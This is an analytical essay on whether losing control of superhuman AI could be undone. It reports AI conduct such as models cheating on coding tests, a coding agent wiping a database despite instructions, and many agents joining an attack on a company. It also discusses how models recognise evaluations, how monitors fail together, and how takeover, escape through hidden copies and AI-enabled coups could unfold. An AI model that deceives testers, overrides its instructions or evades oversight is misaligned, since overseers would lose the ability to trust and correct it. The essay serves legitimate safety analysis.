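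Using different models would help, though probably less than it seems. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had 27 versions of the same program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. On average a version failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs, but several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are simply hard, so where one programmer makes a mistake, another is likely to as well.

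Testing can miss shared failures. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years and probably never see it happen. They might conclude that the pair was a thousand times more reliable than it really was. Companies that use one AI system to monitor another have the same problem, especially if both systems learned from similar data.

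### Good behaviour while the prize is small

Being watched doesn't make a bridge stronger, but it may make an agent behave better. The agent may also behave well because it doesn't yet have enough to gain from betrayal.

Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new manager would steal if the sum were large enough and the risk of getting caught small enough. Otherwise the manager is honest. Both kinds of manager handle petty cash correctly, because it isn't worth risking a career for. Under Bayes' rule, the employer weights the prior probability of each kind by the chance that it would produce the observed record. Since both kinds pass every petty cash test, the chance that the manager is dishonest is still 10 per cent after 1,000 clean tests. By the rule of three, the employer can be confident that the manager steals from petty cash less than 0.3 per cent of the time,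 but this is irrelevant to what the manager would do with the company's main account.

Yudkowsky similarly argues that seeing what a person does with ten dollars can't show whether to trust them with a billion, because they can work out when stealing would be worthwhile. He also imagines a Greek city whose philosophers choose a future dictator by observing how virtuously a boy behaves. The boy knows that they are watching and that adults can punish him, and he will be a different person by the time he rules. So even a boy who doesn't plan to deceive anyone could pass the test and become a bad dictator.

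The employer's result assumes that a thief never fails a test. If thieves sometimes fail and honest managers always pass, the probability that a manager with a clean record is a thief falls quickly as the record grows.

| Chance that a thief fails any one test | Chance that a thief passes all 1,000 | Chance that the manager is a thief after 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 9.9% |
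| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | About 1 in 200,000 |

A clean record is strong evidence against a clumsy betrayer, because keeping up a deception through thousands of varied situations is difficult. Developers can also put the same AI model through a situation many times with small changes, which no employer can do with a manager. But this evidence is weakest against an agent that is good at choosing when to betray, and a superhuman AI would presumably be very good at that.

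We can learn more from one convincing temptation than from 1,000 feeble ones. Some police forces run integrity tests in which an officer finds planted cash and seems to be alone with it. If an officer has a 10 per cent chance of being a thief, and nine thieves in ten would take the money, handing it in lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. The test works because the officer believes the opportunity is real while the police force risks very little.

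AI developers would like to do the same with fake systems and fake secrets, but their models sometimes recognise the test. In recent studies, leading language models could tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance, and developers have reported models remarking in their written reasoning that a scenario looked artificial. These findings don't show that any model is deceiving its testers, since a model that recognises a test may still behave the same way outside it, but they do make a pass less informative. If thieves recognised nine out of ten planted temptations and handed in the cash only in those cases, one pass would lower the chance that someone was a thief only from 10 per cent to about 9.

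### What employers rely on

Employers usually decide whom to trust by raising the stakes in stages rather than by testing people. A clerk might begin with the petty cash, later handle payments to suppliers, and control the accounts only after some years. At each stage the employer weeds out people who would steal that much and accepts an occasional loss of that size. Someone waiting for a chance to steal more will pass, and the final stage always involves more money than the person has ever handled. The conduct of Nick Leeson, Jérôme Kerviel and Kweku Adoboli in their back-office jobs was poor evidence of what they would do with a trading account.

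References let employers learn from one another's losses. A previous employer's praise is most useful if that employer trusted the candidate with similar sums and would have noticed a theft. Nobody could give such a reference for the first AI system able to take over, since nobody would have employed one before. Copies of the system might have worked for thousands of firms, but only at stakes where even a dishonest system had good reason to behave well.

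Penalties reduce an employer's need to know whether a worker is honest. If theft usually leads to prison, many would-be thieves will behave much like honest people. That is one reason people can delegate to strangers with thin records. But the threat of punishment can't deter an agent if nobody would be able to punish it after a betrayal. Raising the stakes in stages fails with such an agent too, because the employer must be able to recover from a betrayal at every stage, including the last.

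### Records that only survivors can keep

Some failures would also destroy any record of themselves. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that people will underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that tend to leave no observers, such as the largest asteroid impacts. Suppose a catastrophe strikes half of all planets like Earth, and only a tenth of the planets it strikes later have anyone to study the past. Of every 100 planets, 50 escape and 5 are struck but still have observers. Observers on only 5 of those 55 planets, about 9 per cent, would find the catastrophe in their past. If it always prevented observers, nobody would find it in their past.

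The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that the missing histories don't bias estimates of risk the way survivorship bias does. Suppose a planet is equally likely to be safe or to have a 50 per cent chance of destruction in every million years, and its inhabitants find a clean record going back ten million years. A dangerous planet would last that long only about once in 1,000 times, so the inhabitants have good reason to think theirs is safe. The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example supports this reasoning. A prisoner who survives because 50 trained marksmen all miss can reasonably suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could never have observed them hitting him.

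If the prisoner instead treats his survival as given, he learns nothing from it, and the planet's inhabitants should still think danger and safety are equally likely. Philosophers disagree about when people should treat their own existence as given. Thomas's side seems stronger where people already existed and might have died, as is the case for anyone asking whether humanity will survive its own inventions.

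The dispute over survivorship bias matters little for AI, because superhuman AI has never existed and so has no record, clean or otherwise. It also matters little for most failures of human delegation, which left witnesses, as the fall of a dynasty or a bank did. Even if survivorship bias doesn't distort a technology's clean record, a short record can exclude only fairly high risks. Governments have entrusted nuclear weapons to their officers since 1945, and nobody has used one in war since that year. If those 81 years are treated as independent and alike, the rule of three excludes only a yearly chance of use above about 4 per cent.

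### When the safety argument is wrong

Since nobody can observe a very low rate of final failure directly, people who claim one must rely on an argument, which may contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the consequence in *Probing the Improbable* (2010):

total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

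Suppose a safety argument puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 risk of disaster if it is. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. Reducing the calculated risk to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

Serious experts make such mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg mention Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The physicists understood nuclear reactions well, but their model wrongly treated one form of lithium in the bomb as practically inert. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15, and fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

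In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that their earlier argument still held. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to ask whether the simulation was accurate and the program judging the results was correct. Mathematical proofs have a similar weakness because they apply to a description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real thing. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without such figures, it is hard to know what chance of error to put into the formula.

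The reliability claims that engineers had to support became stronger over time. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station could fail no more than once in 10 million demands, while the system for a reactor proposed about 20 years later could fail no more than once in a billion.

A second safety argument can help if it is likely to be right when the first is wrong. Two independent arguments, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, would both be flawed in only one case in a million. But arguments often share assumptions, and experts make similar mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. For example, two tests of an AI model's honesty would both fail if the model could tell when it was being tested.

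How much a flaw in a safety argument matters also depends on what people would believe without the argument. An error in a particle accelerator's safety calculation would matter little, because the evidence from cosmic rays would still stand, but there is no comparable evidence for superhuman AI. If someone would put the risk of an irreversible failure at 10 per cent without a safety argument, and thinks the argument has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, they should still put the risk at about one in 1,000, even if a correct argument would rule out failure entirely.

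## Would a failure of control over superhuman AI be beyond repair?

Estimates like these matter most if a failure of control over superhuman AI would be irreversible. Most failures of human delegation were reversible because the agent's reach was limited, someone outside its control could stop it, most other agents kept doing their jobs, and people could rebuild. Critics of the reassuring argument have to show that these conditions would fail with AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that evidence of a possible disaster isn't evidence that nobody could recover from it. Each step from the first fault to a permanent loss needs its own argument.

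### Degrees of losing control

Official definitions disagree about how hard it must be to regain control before a case counts as "loss of control". The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers counts any case where people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, note that this could include past incidents, such as a coding agent wiping a company's database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by an international panel of experts, counted only cases with "no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses almost the same words and includes cases where people give up control passively. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts cases where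 regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible".

Stix and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose three grades of loss of control. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, with human extinction as their example. They found 40 scenarios in the 130 works they reviewed. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost, and four of those ended in extinction.

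Stix and colleagues meant to rate each scenario on its severity and its persistence, which is how hard it would be to interrupt the harm. Persistence is the better guide to whether people could recover. But the scenarios gave too little detail to estimate it separately, so the researchers used the same economic figure for both. Their chart therefore can't distinguish an expensive disaster that people could stop from a cheaper one that they couldn't. They also leave out scenarios in which people survive but gradually lose influence over what happens.

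Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes the two cases in the 2026 definition. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need plans for containing the system and recovering afterwards. If it would be impossible, such plans are useless, and only precautions taken beforehand can help. He adds that a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction, because people might live on indefinitely in a world they could no longer influence.

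Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so it always belongs to a particular person or group and exists at a particular level. On this definition, the Ayyubids lost control of Egypt in 1250 while Egyptian farmers kept control of their farms. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, because enough disruption can stop them from achieving their goals.

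### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a position from which an agent or group could disempower everyone else if it tried. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds that AI systems might have.

| Who could disempower humanity | What would have to happen | How people might prevent the situation |
|---|---|---|
| One agent acting alone | That agent tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any single system |
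| Several agents acting together | All of them try, and they coordinate | Depend less on AI agents to restrain other AI agents, and stop them from coordinating |
| Several agents acting separately within a short time | All of them seek power in that time, even without any contact | Very hard to prevent, because blocking contact isn't enough |
| Several agents acting separately over a long time | All of them seek power at some point in that time | Notice and correct each case before the next |

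A system that is able to take over won't necessarily try, and Carlsmith leaves open how likely AI systems are to want power. He thinks people should aim never to let a single AI system become able to take over alone. They could manage this if power stayed widely spread and defences kept improving, but it would be much harder if one system could rapidly copy and improve itself.

Carlsmith is less hopeful about preventing groups of agents from gaining a position where they could take over. Defending against a superhuman hacker may require a superhuman defender, and checking the work of an AI assistant that nobody understands may require another AI system. The agents that stop one system from taking over might then be able to take over together. They would need a way to coordinate, though, and people might be able to deny them unmonitored channels. Software that isn't an agent, or tools that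 people can fully inspect, could also do some of the guarding. Carlsmith thinks such measures might work for somewhat superhuman systems but doubts that they would work for much more capable ones.

There may also be no clear moment when a system gains a decisive advantage. Each new system might have a slightly better chance of succeeding than the last, and people might not notice when that chance became serious.

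### How far could one system reach?

Carlsmith says that no human today could take over the world without other humans' cooperation. The plotters in Benin in December 2025 failed partly because other troops stayed loyal, and Nick Leeson needed his managers to keep sending him money. An AI system might be able to get helpers by copying itself. Carlsmith would usually treat copies working towards the same outcome as a single agent, since they would have no disagreement to exploit.

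The evidence that AI systems could spread like this was mixed, even in studies of fairly recent models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. It rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which describes the quality of the evidence, not the odds. It had only two studies of autonomous replication, meaning a system's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running without human help, and their results conflicted.

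The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, and none resembled real use closely enough to earn a high rating. Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically. The lack of strong evidence is therefore only weakly reassuring.

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people too easily treat intelligence as power. A system can affect the world only through the access and resources it has, and people mostly decide how much it gets. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI over decades, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. That would leave time to limit each system's reach, much as Timothy B. Lee recommends limiting an employee's access.

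Stix and colleagues doubt that people will keep to those limits. They expect commercial and strategic pressure to put AI systems in charge of more important work, with broader permissions, until some systems could cause a loss of control if anything set them off. A malfunction might set off even a system with the right goals. People would have to prevent every such trigger for as long as the systems kept that access. Their situation would resemble that of the town that chose the arrangement with a small chance of total ruin every year, though Stix and colleagues don't estimate how large the chance would be.

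People could also use AI to remove the need for other people's cooperation, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025). A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers to carry out orders and officials to run the government, and any of them might refuse. If AI systems could do this work, a very small group, or even one person, might be able to seize power, including in an established democracy.

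They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company might secretly train its models to be loyal to himself, and the government might later use those models in its armed forces without noticing. Or a few people might have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. They recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have exclusive use of the most capable systems.

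This would first be a failure to control human agents, and it might be confined to one country. But it would also weaken protection against AI systems. A plotter who had replaced his human soldiers with machines would have nobody to turn to if the machines disobeyed. And if a country's army consisted of machines, an AI system seeking power would not need to win over human soldiers.

### Who could stop it?

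Some writers expect power to remain spread among many institutions however capable AI becomes. They imagine rival firms and governments using many different AI designs. If one firm's AI system tried to seize power, the police and armies opposing it would have AI systems too. People could have AI advisers, as they have lawyers now, and stop using those with poor records. Even disloyal advisers might behave well if they watched one another and people rewarded whichever one reported a betrayal.

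Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to strengthen this kind of resilience, meaning preparations that limit the damage when something goes wrong. They support protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents, and using AI to find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers exploit them. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers because society would then depend heavily on a few systems. Critics who fear superhuman AI sometimes propose this restriction. If they are wrong about how quickly AI will advance, it could make society more vulnerable.

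Rival AI systems might restrain one another, but only if they stay rivals. If competing firms used copies of the same few models, and every copy shared a goal, the copies could have more in common with one another than with the firms that used them.

People would also have to know which adviser to believe. They could settle some disputes by comparing the advisers' records, because a bad prediction about next month soon becomes obvious. But two AI advisers could agree about everything that people can check within three months and disagree about what a plan will do in five years. If people lost control by following the wrong advice, they would discover the adviser's error when it was too late to help them.

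Rival systems that obeyed the law might not protect people either. Property law protects those it recognises as owners, and it has never recognised farm animals. Pensioners are a more encouraging comparison, since they keep their property without working. But most workers expect to grow old, and many have elderly parents, so they have reasons to support pensioners' rights. It isn't clear that firms and governments run by AI would have similar reasons to protect people.

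Outsiders also need to understand what an agent is doing before they can correct it. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that theories of government assume that the people in charge and the people they govern have roughly comparable minds. Legislators don't need a central banker's expertise to see whether inflation is on target, question the governor, and appoint someone else. If the bank explains itself badly, the other checks still work.

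Rost then imagines a superhuman AI system with a limited, lawful role in government, and assumes that it at least tries to do its job. Its overseers might be unable to follow its reasons, judge its answers, or be sure it couldn't evade a penalty. The checks would no longer be independent of one another, because all of them rely on the overseers' ability to judge the system for themselves.

Rost uses the Roman dictatorship as an example of power that people managed to take back. In an emergency, the Senate could appoint a dictator for up to six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis and resigned after 16 days. Rost thinks this worked because the dictator's advantage over other Romans was limited and they could punish him for staying on. Neither would be true of a system far more capable than everyone overseeing it.

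Rost considers the objection that this result is built in. The tests come from democratic theory, which requires citizens to understand how they are governed, and the imagined system is by definition beyond their understanding. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, such as central banks and emergency powers, so they don't fail everything. But the result for superhuman AI still follows largely from how Rost describes the system. The argument is more useful for explaining why several safeguards could fail at once.

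Rost also admits that part of the verdict would change if the system's reasoning were merely hidden, since researchers might develop tools to reveal it. Several systems that checked one another might solve some of the problems, but that would again depend largely on people's ability to keep the systems from colluding.

### Would AI systems fail together?

The danger that copies of one model will share a flaw extends beyond a single firm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a few models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin products in healthcare, finance and education. A fault in one of them can spread to every product that depends on it. Separately developed models may also share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

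But a shared fault is much less serious than a shared attempt to gain power. If one model gave the same wrong advice in a thousand hospitals, many patients could suffer, but the hospitals could stop using it. The failure would be irreversible only if the systems also resisted correction, or if people depended on them too heavily to switch them off.

Carlsmith describes ways that many AI agents could turn on people at about the same time without planning it. A war or natural disaster might give many of them a new reason to try to seize power by making success more likely. One agent's open attempt might also prompt others to join, either for a share of the gains or because its defeat would leave them in a weaker position. Carlsmith quotes Paul Christiano, who expects an unrecoverable catastrophe to begin during such a crisis. A few automated systems would fail after a local shock, their failures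 would put other systems into conditions unlike those of their training, and frightened people would make further mistakes.

The time between the failures would matter a great deal. Suppose one AI system escapes from a laboratory and starts copying itself in one country, and an unrelated system does the same in another. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins, but if they are a few days apart, people must deal with both at once.

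Many agents from one developer may act together, though they don't all act alike. In July 2026, according to the research organisation METR, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. A human conspiracy on that scale would probably be much harder to organise.

One of Carlsmith's readers thought this kind of reasoning had misled people before. If people had been told decades ago that everyone would rely on an AI assistant in their phone to find the shops, they might have feared that it could take over the world. Yet nobody expects Apple's Siri to send everyone the wrong way at once. The comparison is a fair warning against predicting how future systems will behave without studying them. But Siri can't plan or coordinate such a thing, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about systems that could.

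### Could people rebuild?

Large disasters don't usually destroy the ability to recover from them. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in many places and circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster wouldn't automatically kill everyone. Civilisation could also recover without restoring today's institutions. Anyone who predicts extinction or permanent collapse therefore has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere.

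Survivors of an accident can start rebuilding as soon as the danger has passed, but survivors of a hostile AI takeover would first have to defeat a system that might see their recovery as a threat. Skilled people and spare machinery would help only if someone could stop the system from interfering.

Gruetzemacher proposes to do this by attacking what an AI system needs to operate: data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. The response would depend on the cause. When automated systems interact badly by accident, breaking the link between them may be enough, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. A system that resists deliberately would require more drastic steps, from isolating parts of the network to shutting down power and production.

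Even after being contained, the system could escape again. It might have hidden dormant copies on devices around the world, or it might persuade people to let it out. If officials restored the network before removing every copy, they could face the same problem again. A shutdown could also do enormous harm. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could cause a supply chain catastrophe and that losing power could cut off life support equipment. Leaders might therefore hesitate to order a shutdown, especially if they weren't sure that the system had escaped their control. He recommends preparing food, medicine and electricity supplies in advance, so that a shutdown would hurt people less and leaders would be more willing to order one.

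He also thinks that better engineering could make recovery extremely costly rather than impossible in some cases. Machines could require a cryptographic key before acting, and people could keep physical switches for shutting down power plants. Even a superhuman system can't break the laws of physics or mathematics, so engineers wouldn't always need to outthink it. This seriously challenges the claim that sufficient intelligence defeats any safeguard. But people would still build the equipment and hold the keys, and the system might deceive or bribe them. The switches would also have to be installed before the system could prevent it.

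Recovery also requires someone to notice the failure. Uuk and colleagues warn that in the most severe cases, people might not detect an incident after an AI system's release, trace its cause, or be able to recover from it. They recommend monitoring but don't think it is enough by itself.

### Losing control without a takeover

Carlsmith's four kinds of advantage all involve AI systems seeking power. One reader objected that people could lose meaningful control before any system was strong enough to take over, because increasingly capable AI favoured firms and governments that left people out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) develops this idea in detail. In its scenario, no AI system rebels or plots, and there is no sudden failure for people to contain.

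Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Workers have long received about 60 per cent of economic output in the United States, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Firms therefore have to attract workers and please customers. Governments need taxpayers and staff, and people can vote, strike or take their money elsewhere. Even terrible regimes have depended on people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence eventually brought down those that failed to meet basic needs.

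AI could remove that dependence. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that delegated more to AI. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for people to protect their economic position through politics. Kulveit and colleagues add that giving each AI system the goals its designer intended wouldn't solve this, because an AI system that pursued its firm's goals would still help the firm compete.

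As in Christiano's scenario, people might be richer for a while, living on investments or government payments while AI systems made more and more of the important decisions. In a worse version, AI-run businesses would bid up the price of land, energy and materials until people struggled to afford necessities.

Loss of control could be permanent because people would have given up the means of reversing it. Citizens of Guinea-Bissau may one day be able to vote out the people now in power, and the country's rulers still need soldiers, clerks and farmers. If AI systems did all that work, people who objected would have little to withhold. If the same change had happened everywhere, no outsider could help either.

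Competition among AI systems, which some expect to protect people, drives this scenario. The scenario's weakness is that a slow process leaves people time to respond. They could raise taxes on AI firms, share out ownership, or require human decisions in government while they still had the votes and the wealth to do so. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, although its democratic institutions were already strong. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, and they expect countries and firms that resist it to lose out to those that don't.

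Their argument also assumes that AI will eventually be able to replace people in almost every role. If people remain necessary for some important work, they will keep some bargaining power. Even if they don't, it is unclear when the loss would become irreversible. Citizens could still vote to raise taxes on AI firms, as long as officials carried out the law and the army obeyed the government. If AI systems had taken over both jobs, the vote would take effect only if the people or systems directing them respected it.

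## Can smaller AI failures teach enough beforehand?

If losing control of a superhuman AI would be irreversible, people have to learn how to prevent it by learning from survivable failures, which will involve weaker systems or smaller stakes. Organisations already learn to manage human agents this way, and Timothy B. Lee expects them to do the same with AI agents. His critics doubt that the lessons would still hold for a system nobody could stop.

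### The first critical try

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect disaster from AI. One was that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means giving an AI system goals that don't lead it to harm people, and the critical try comes when someone first runs a system that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. Yudkowsky accepted that people could learn plenty from weaker systems first, but he expected many problems to appear only in stronger ones. One such problem is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If about half of the problems appear before this one, the rest will appear after systems have begun deceiving the people who study them.

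Paul Christiano replied that Yudkowsky often blurred this claim with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before the critical try. Christiano expects them to learn a lot. Sam Marks, another researcher, added that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some practice.

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith gives the example of developers who catch AI systems attempting a takeover and learn from that. He also notes that people sometimes succeed at very hard things on the first try, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in similar enough conditions. Two months before the first landing, Apollo 10 took a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and back. Carlsmith thinks the main worry about first critical tries is that nobody can rehearse like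 this with AI, perhaps because the systems would work against the rehearsal. He treats this as a separate claim that needs its own argument.

Yudkowsky answered his critics in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, denying that he ever said people can learn nothing beforehand. He says that people on past projects had learned a great deal but "had not learned enough". One of his readers said the question is whether people learn enough about alignment, not whether they learn anything.

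In the discussion that followed, Marks restated his view that each level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. He therefore accepts that there will be critical tries, but he thinks work with weaker systems can substantially lower the chance of catastrophe. How much it helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. He objects that Yudkowsky describes many ways this preparation could fail but rarely discusses the best reasons for expecting it to work. That is a fair criticism of the post, which gives no way to estimate how much of the risk preparation would remove. Both men accept that critical tries exist and that experience helps, but they disagree about how much it helps, which neither has measured.

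In another comment, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo breaks the phrase into its two parts. Whether something is a "first" try is a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit was very much a first try, but the eleventh flight of an identical capsule to the space station, with different astronauts, is hardly one. A try is "critical" if its failure would be unacceptable. People can therefore make a critical try safer by rehearsing realistically, which makes it less of a first, or by adding monitoring and backups that let them survive a mistake, which makes it less critical.

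Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI systems will help to build the next. If each try had a two-thirds chance of going well, the chance of two in a row going well would be only 44 per cent. The two-thirds figure is his guess, and he thinks competition between companies makes the real odds much worse.

### A lander, an orbiter and a line of forts

Yudkowsky defends his position with three historical cases. The first is NASA's Viking 1 lander, which had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its designers knew that no engineer could go and fix it, so they had built it to receive new software by radio. In November 1982 NASA sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky's point is that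 being able to send repairs doesn't put a distant machine within reach, because the repair channel itself can fail. People who plan to retrain or shut down a misbehaving AI system depend on such a channel, and the system might have reasons to interfere with it.

The second case is the Mars Observer probe, which went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. Its engineers had experience with earlier probes, knew the relevant physics, tested the parts and spent years looking for faults. Yudkowsky grants that without this work the probe would have failed much sooner. But each probe was built for its own mission, so each could fail in a new way. He adds that AI developers understand what happens inside their models far less well than NASA understood conditions in space.

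The third is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building along its borders in 1929. French commanders expected an army to need at least three days, and more likely a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through faster, and France fell.

Yudkowsky uses this case to answer several objections. France had learned from the First World War, but some of the lessons it drew were wrong. It could survive losing many battles, but it had no second chance at the war. He compares this to a shoe company, which can redesign its shoes many times although its founders usually get only one chance at the business. The invasion was gradual in that one battalion followed another, but France did not have time to rebuild its defences between them.

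One reader responded to this last point that a disaster with AI might unfold slowly enough for governments to act while it was happening, for example by banning the training of new models, whereas forts take years to build and the German advance took days. Another reader described all three cases as failures of control in the engineer's sense, in which something goes off course faster than anyone can correct it. NASA could see that Viking 1 had gone silent but no longer had a way to correct it. With Mars Observer, no sensor showed the vapour building up. France had lookouts and an army but misjudged how fast the Germans would move and how fast it could respond. Correction therefore requires someone who notices the problem, has the means to act and has enough time, and smaller AI failures can provide evidence about all three.

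### What the three cases establish

One of Yudkowsky's readers, citing the historian Bret Devereaux among others, objected that the Maginot Line did what its planners wanted. They hoped to avoid another four years of attrition, so they used forts to push the Germans into Belgium, where the French army could meet them in one decisive battle. The battle took place mostly in Belgium, and the French lost it. Yudkowsky replied that the high command had dismissed a warning from war games about the danger in the Ardennes, and that this was enough to lose the war.

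If the objection is right, the forts are a poor example of a defence that failed, but France still had only one try. The same reader mentions a second mistake that may be more relevant to AI. French leaders misjudged how reversible a defeat would be. They expected it to mean losing colonies and money, as it might have in the previous war, rather than a lasting occupation of Paris. France did recover its independence in 1944, because other countries were still fighting.

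Another reader observed that the war was a single try for Germany too, and Germany's plan worked, so having only one try doesn't make failure likely. A single contest can even help the weaker side. An army with a 70 per cent chance of winning any battle has an 84 per cent chance of winning the best of five, so its opponent would prefer to fight only once. According to this reader, the danger of a single try comes from a large difference between the safe tests and the real event, and from the difficulty of the task itself.

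Several readers asked whether an AI system attempting a takeover would also be trying something for the first time. It would, since no AI system has ever done it, and people might respond in ways it didn't predict. One reader replied that this hardly matters if the AI is capable enough relative to people, since nobody worries about having only one game of chess against a baby. One of the questioners answered that human society is much harder to predict than chess, and that the first system to attempt a takeover probably won't be that far ahead of people. This seems right about early attempts, and is one of the better reasons to expect warnings.

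But an AI system whose plan fails unnoticed can try another, while people lose everything the first time a plan succeeds. Even a failed takeover might do irreparable damage, for instance by releasing a disease. The questioner also worried that companies might treat a series of clumsy attempts as security faults and appear to fix them. The public might then conclude that the danger was exaggerated, while later AI systems learned from their predecessors' mistakes.

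Yudkowsky also chose cases that ended badly. But the two Viking landers, NASA's first attempts to land on Mars, both landed safely. One of his readers, a former aerospace engineer, offered a broader sample from cubesats, the small, cheap satellites that universities often build. Of those launched up to about 2009, around half never made contact or fell silent within days. The failure rate later dropped to about a fifth. The engineer thinks this was mostly because some companies launched many copies of the same satellite, and newcomers could buy parts that had already worked in space.

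The three cases show that earlier experience, careful tests and a built-in means of repair can all be present and still not be enough. We can't infer from these cases how likely this is with AI, because that depends on how much a superhuman system would differ from the weaker ones people had studied.

His readers suggested two comparisons for judging how much practice helps. Physicists worried about a bomb igniting the atmosphere would learn little from testing bombs a tenth and then a fifth of the size, unless the small explosions let them measure something from which they could calculate the effect of the large one. Practice would help more with deflecting an asteroid, because harmless asteroids behave the same way as one heading for Earth. An AI system, however, might behave differently when it has a real opportunity. Developers who expect their lessons to carry over therefore need to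 say what they are measuring and why it should stay the same in a more capable system.

### A plan based on trial and error

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a plan for learning from mistakes in AI models. Developers train a model and then examine it in several largely independent ways, including tests that try to provoke bad behaviour and tools that look for signs of hidden goals inside the model. If they find a warning sign, they look for its cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. Once no warning signs remain, they release the model gradually and keep watching it. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale with Claude 3.7. Early versions cheated on programming tasks, and changes to the training partly fixed the problem.

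The plan assumes that this process will end after fairly few attempts, and that a model with no remaining warning signs will very probably be aligned. The second assumption is weaker if many models fail before one passes. Suppose the tests miss one misaligned model in ten. If only one training attempt in ten produces a misaligned model, a model that passes has about a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned. If nine in ten do, the chance is 47 per cent. A developer will usually get a passing model on the first attempt in the first case, but will need about five attempts in the second. A developer that has failed four times should suspect that it is in the second case, unless it has good evidence that its changes removed the cause of the failures and didn't just teach the model to pass.

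Anthropic acknowledges this danger. The essay suggests that a developer with excellent versions of all the tests might be able to repeat the process thousands of times, but one with only two or three could go wrong after a handful of attempts. The plan also covers only early systems, roughly as capable as human experts. The essay expects the plan's assumptions to start failing with systems that reason much better than people, because existing training methods may stop working and the systems may find ways past the tests that no human tester would think of. By then, Anthropic hopes, AI systems that people have already checked will be able to do much of the safety research. The critical try would then also depend on those systems being reliable.

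### The attack on Hugging Face

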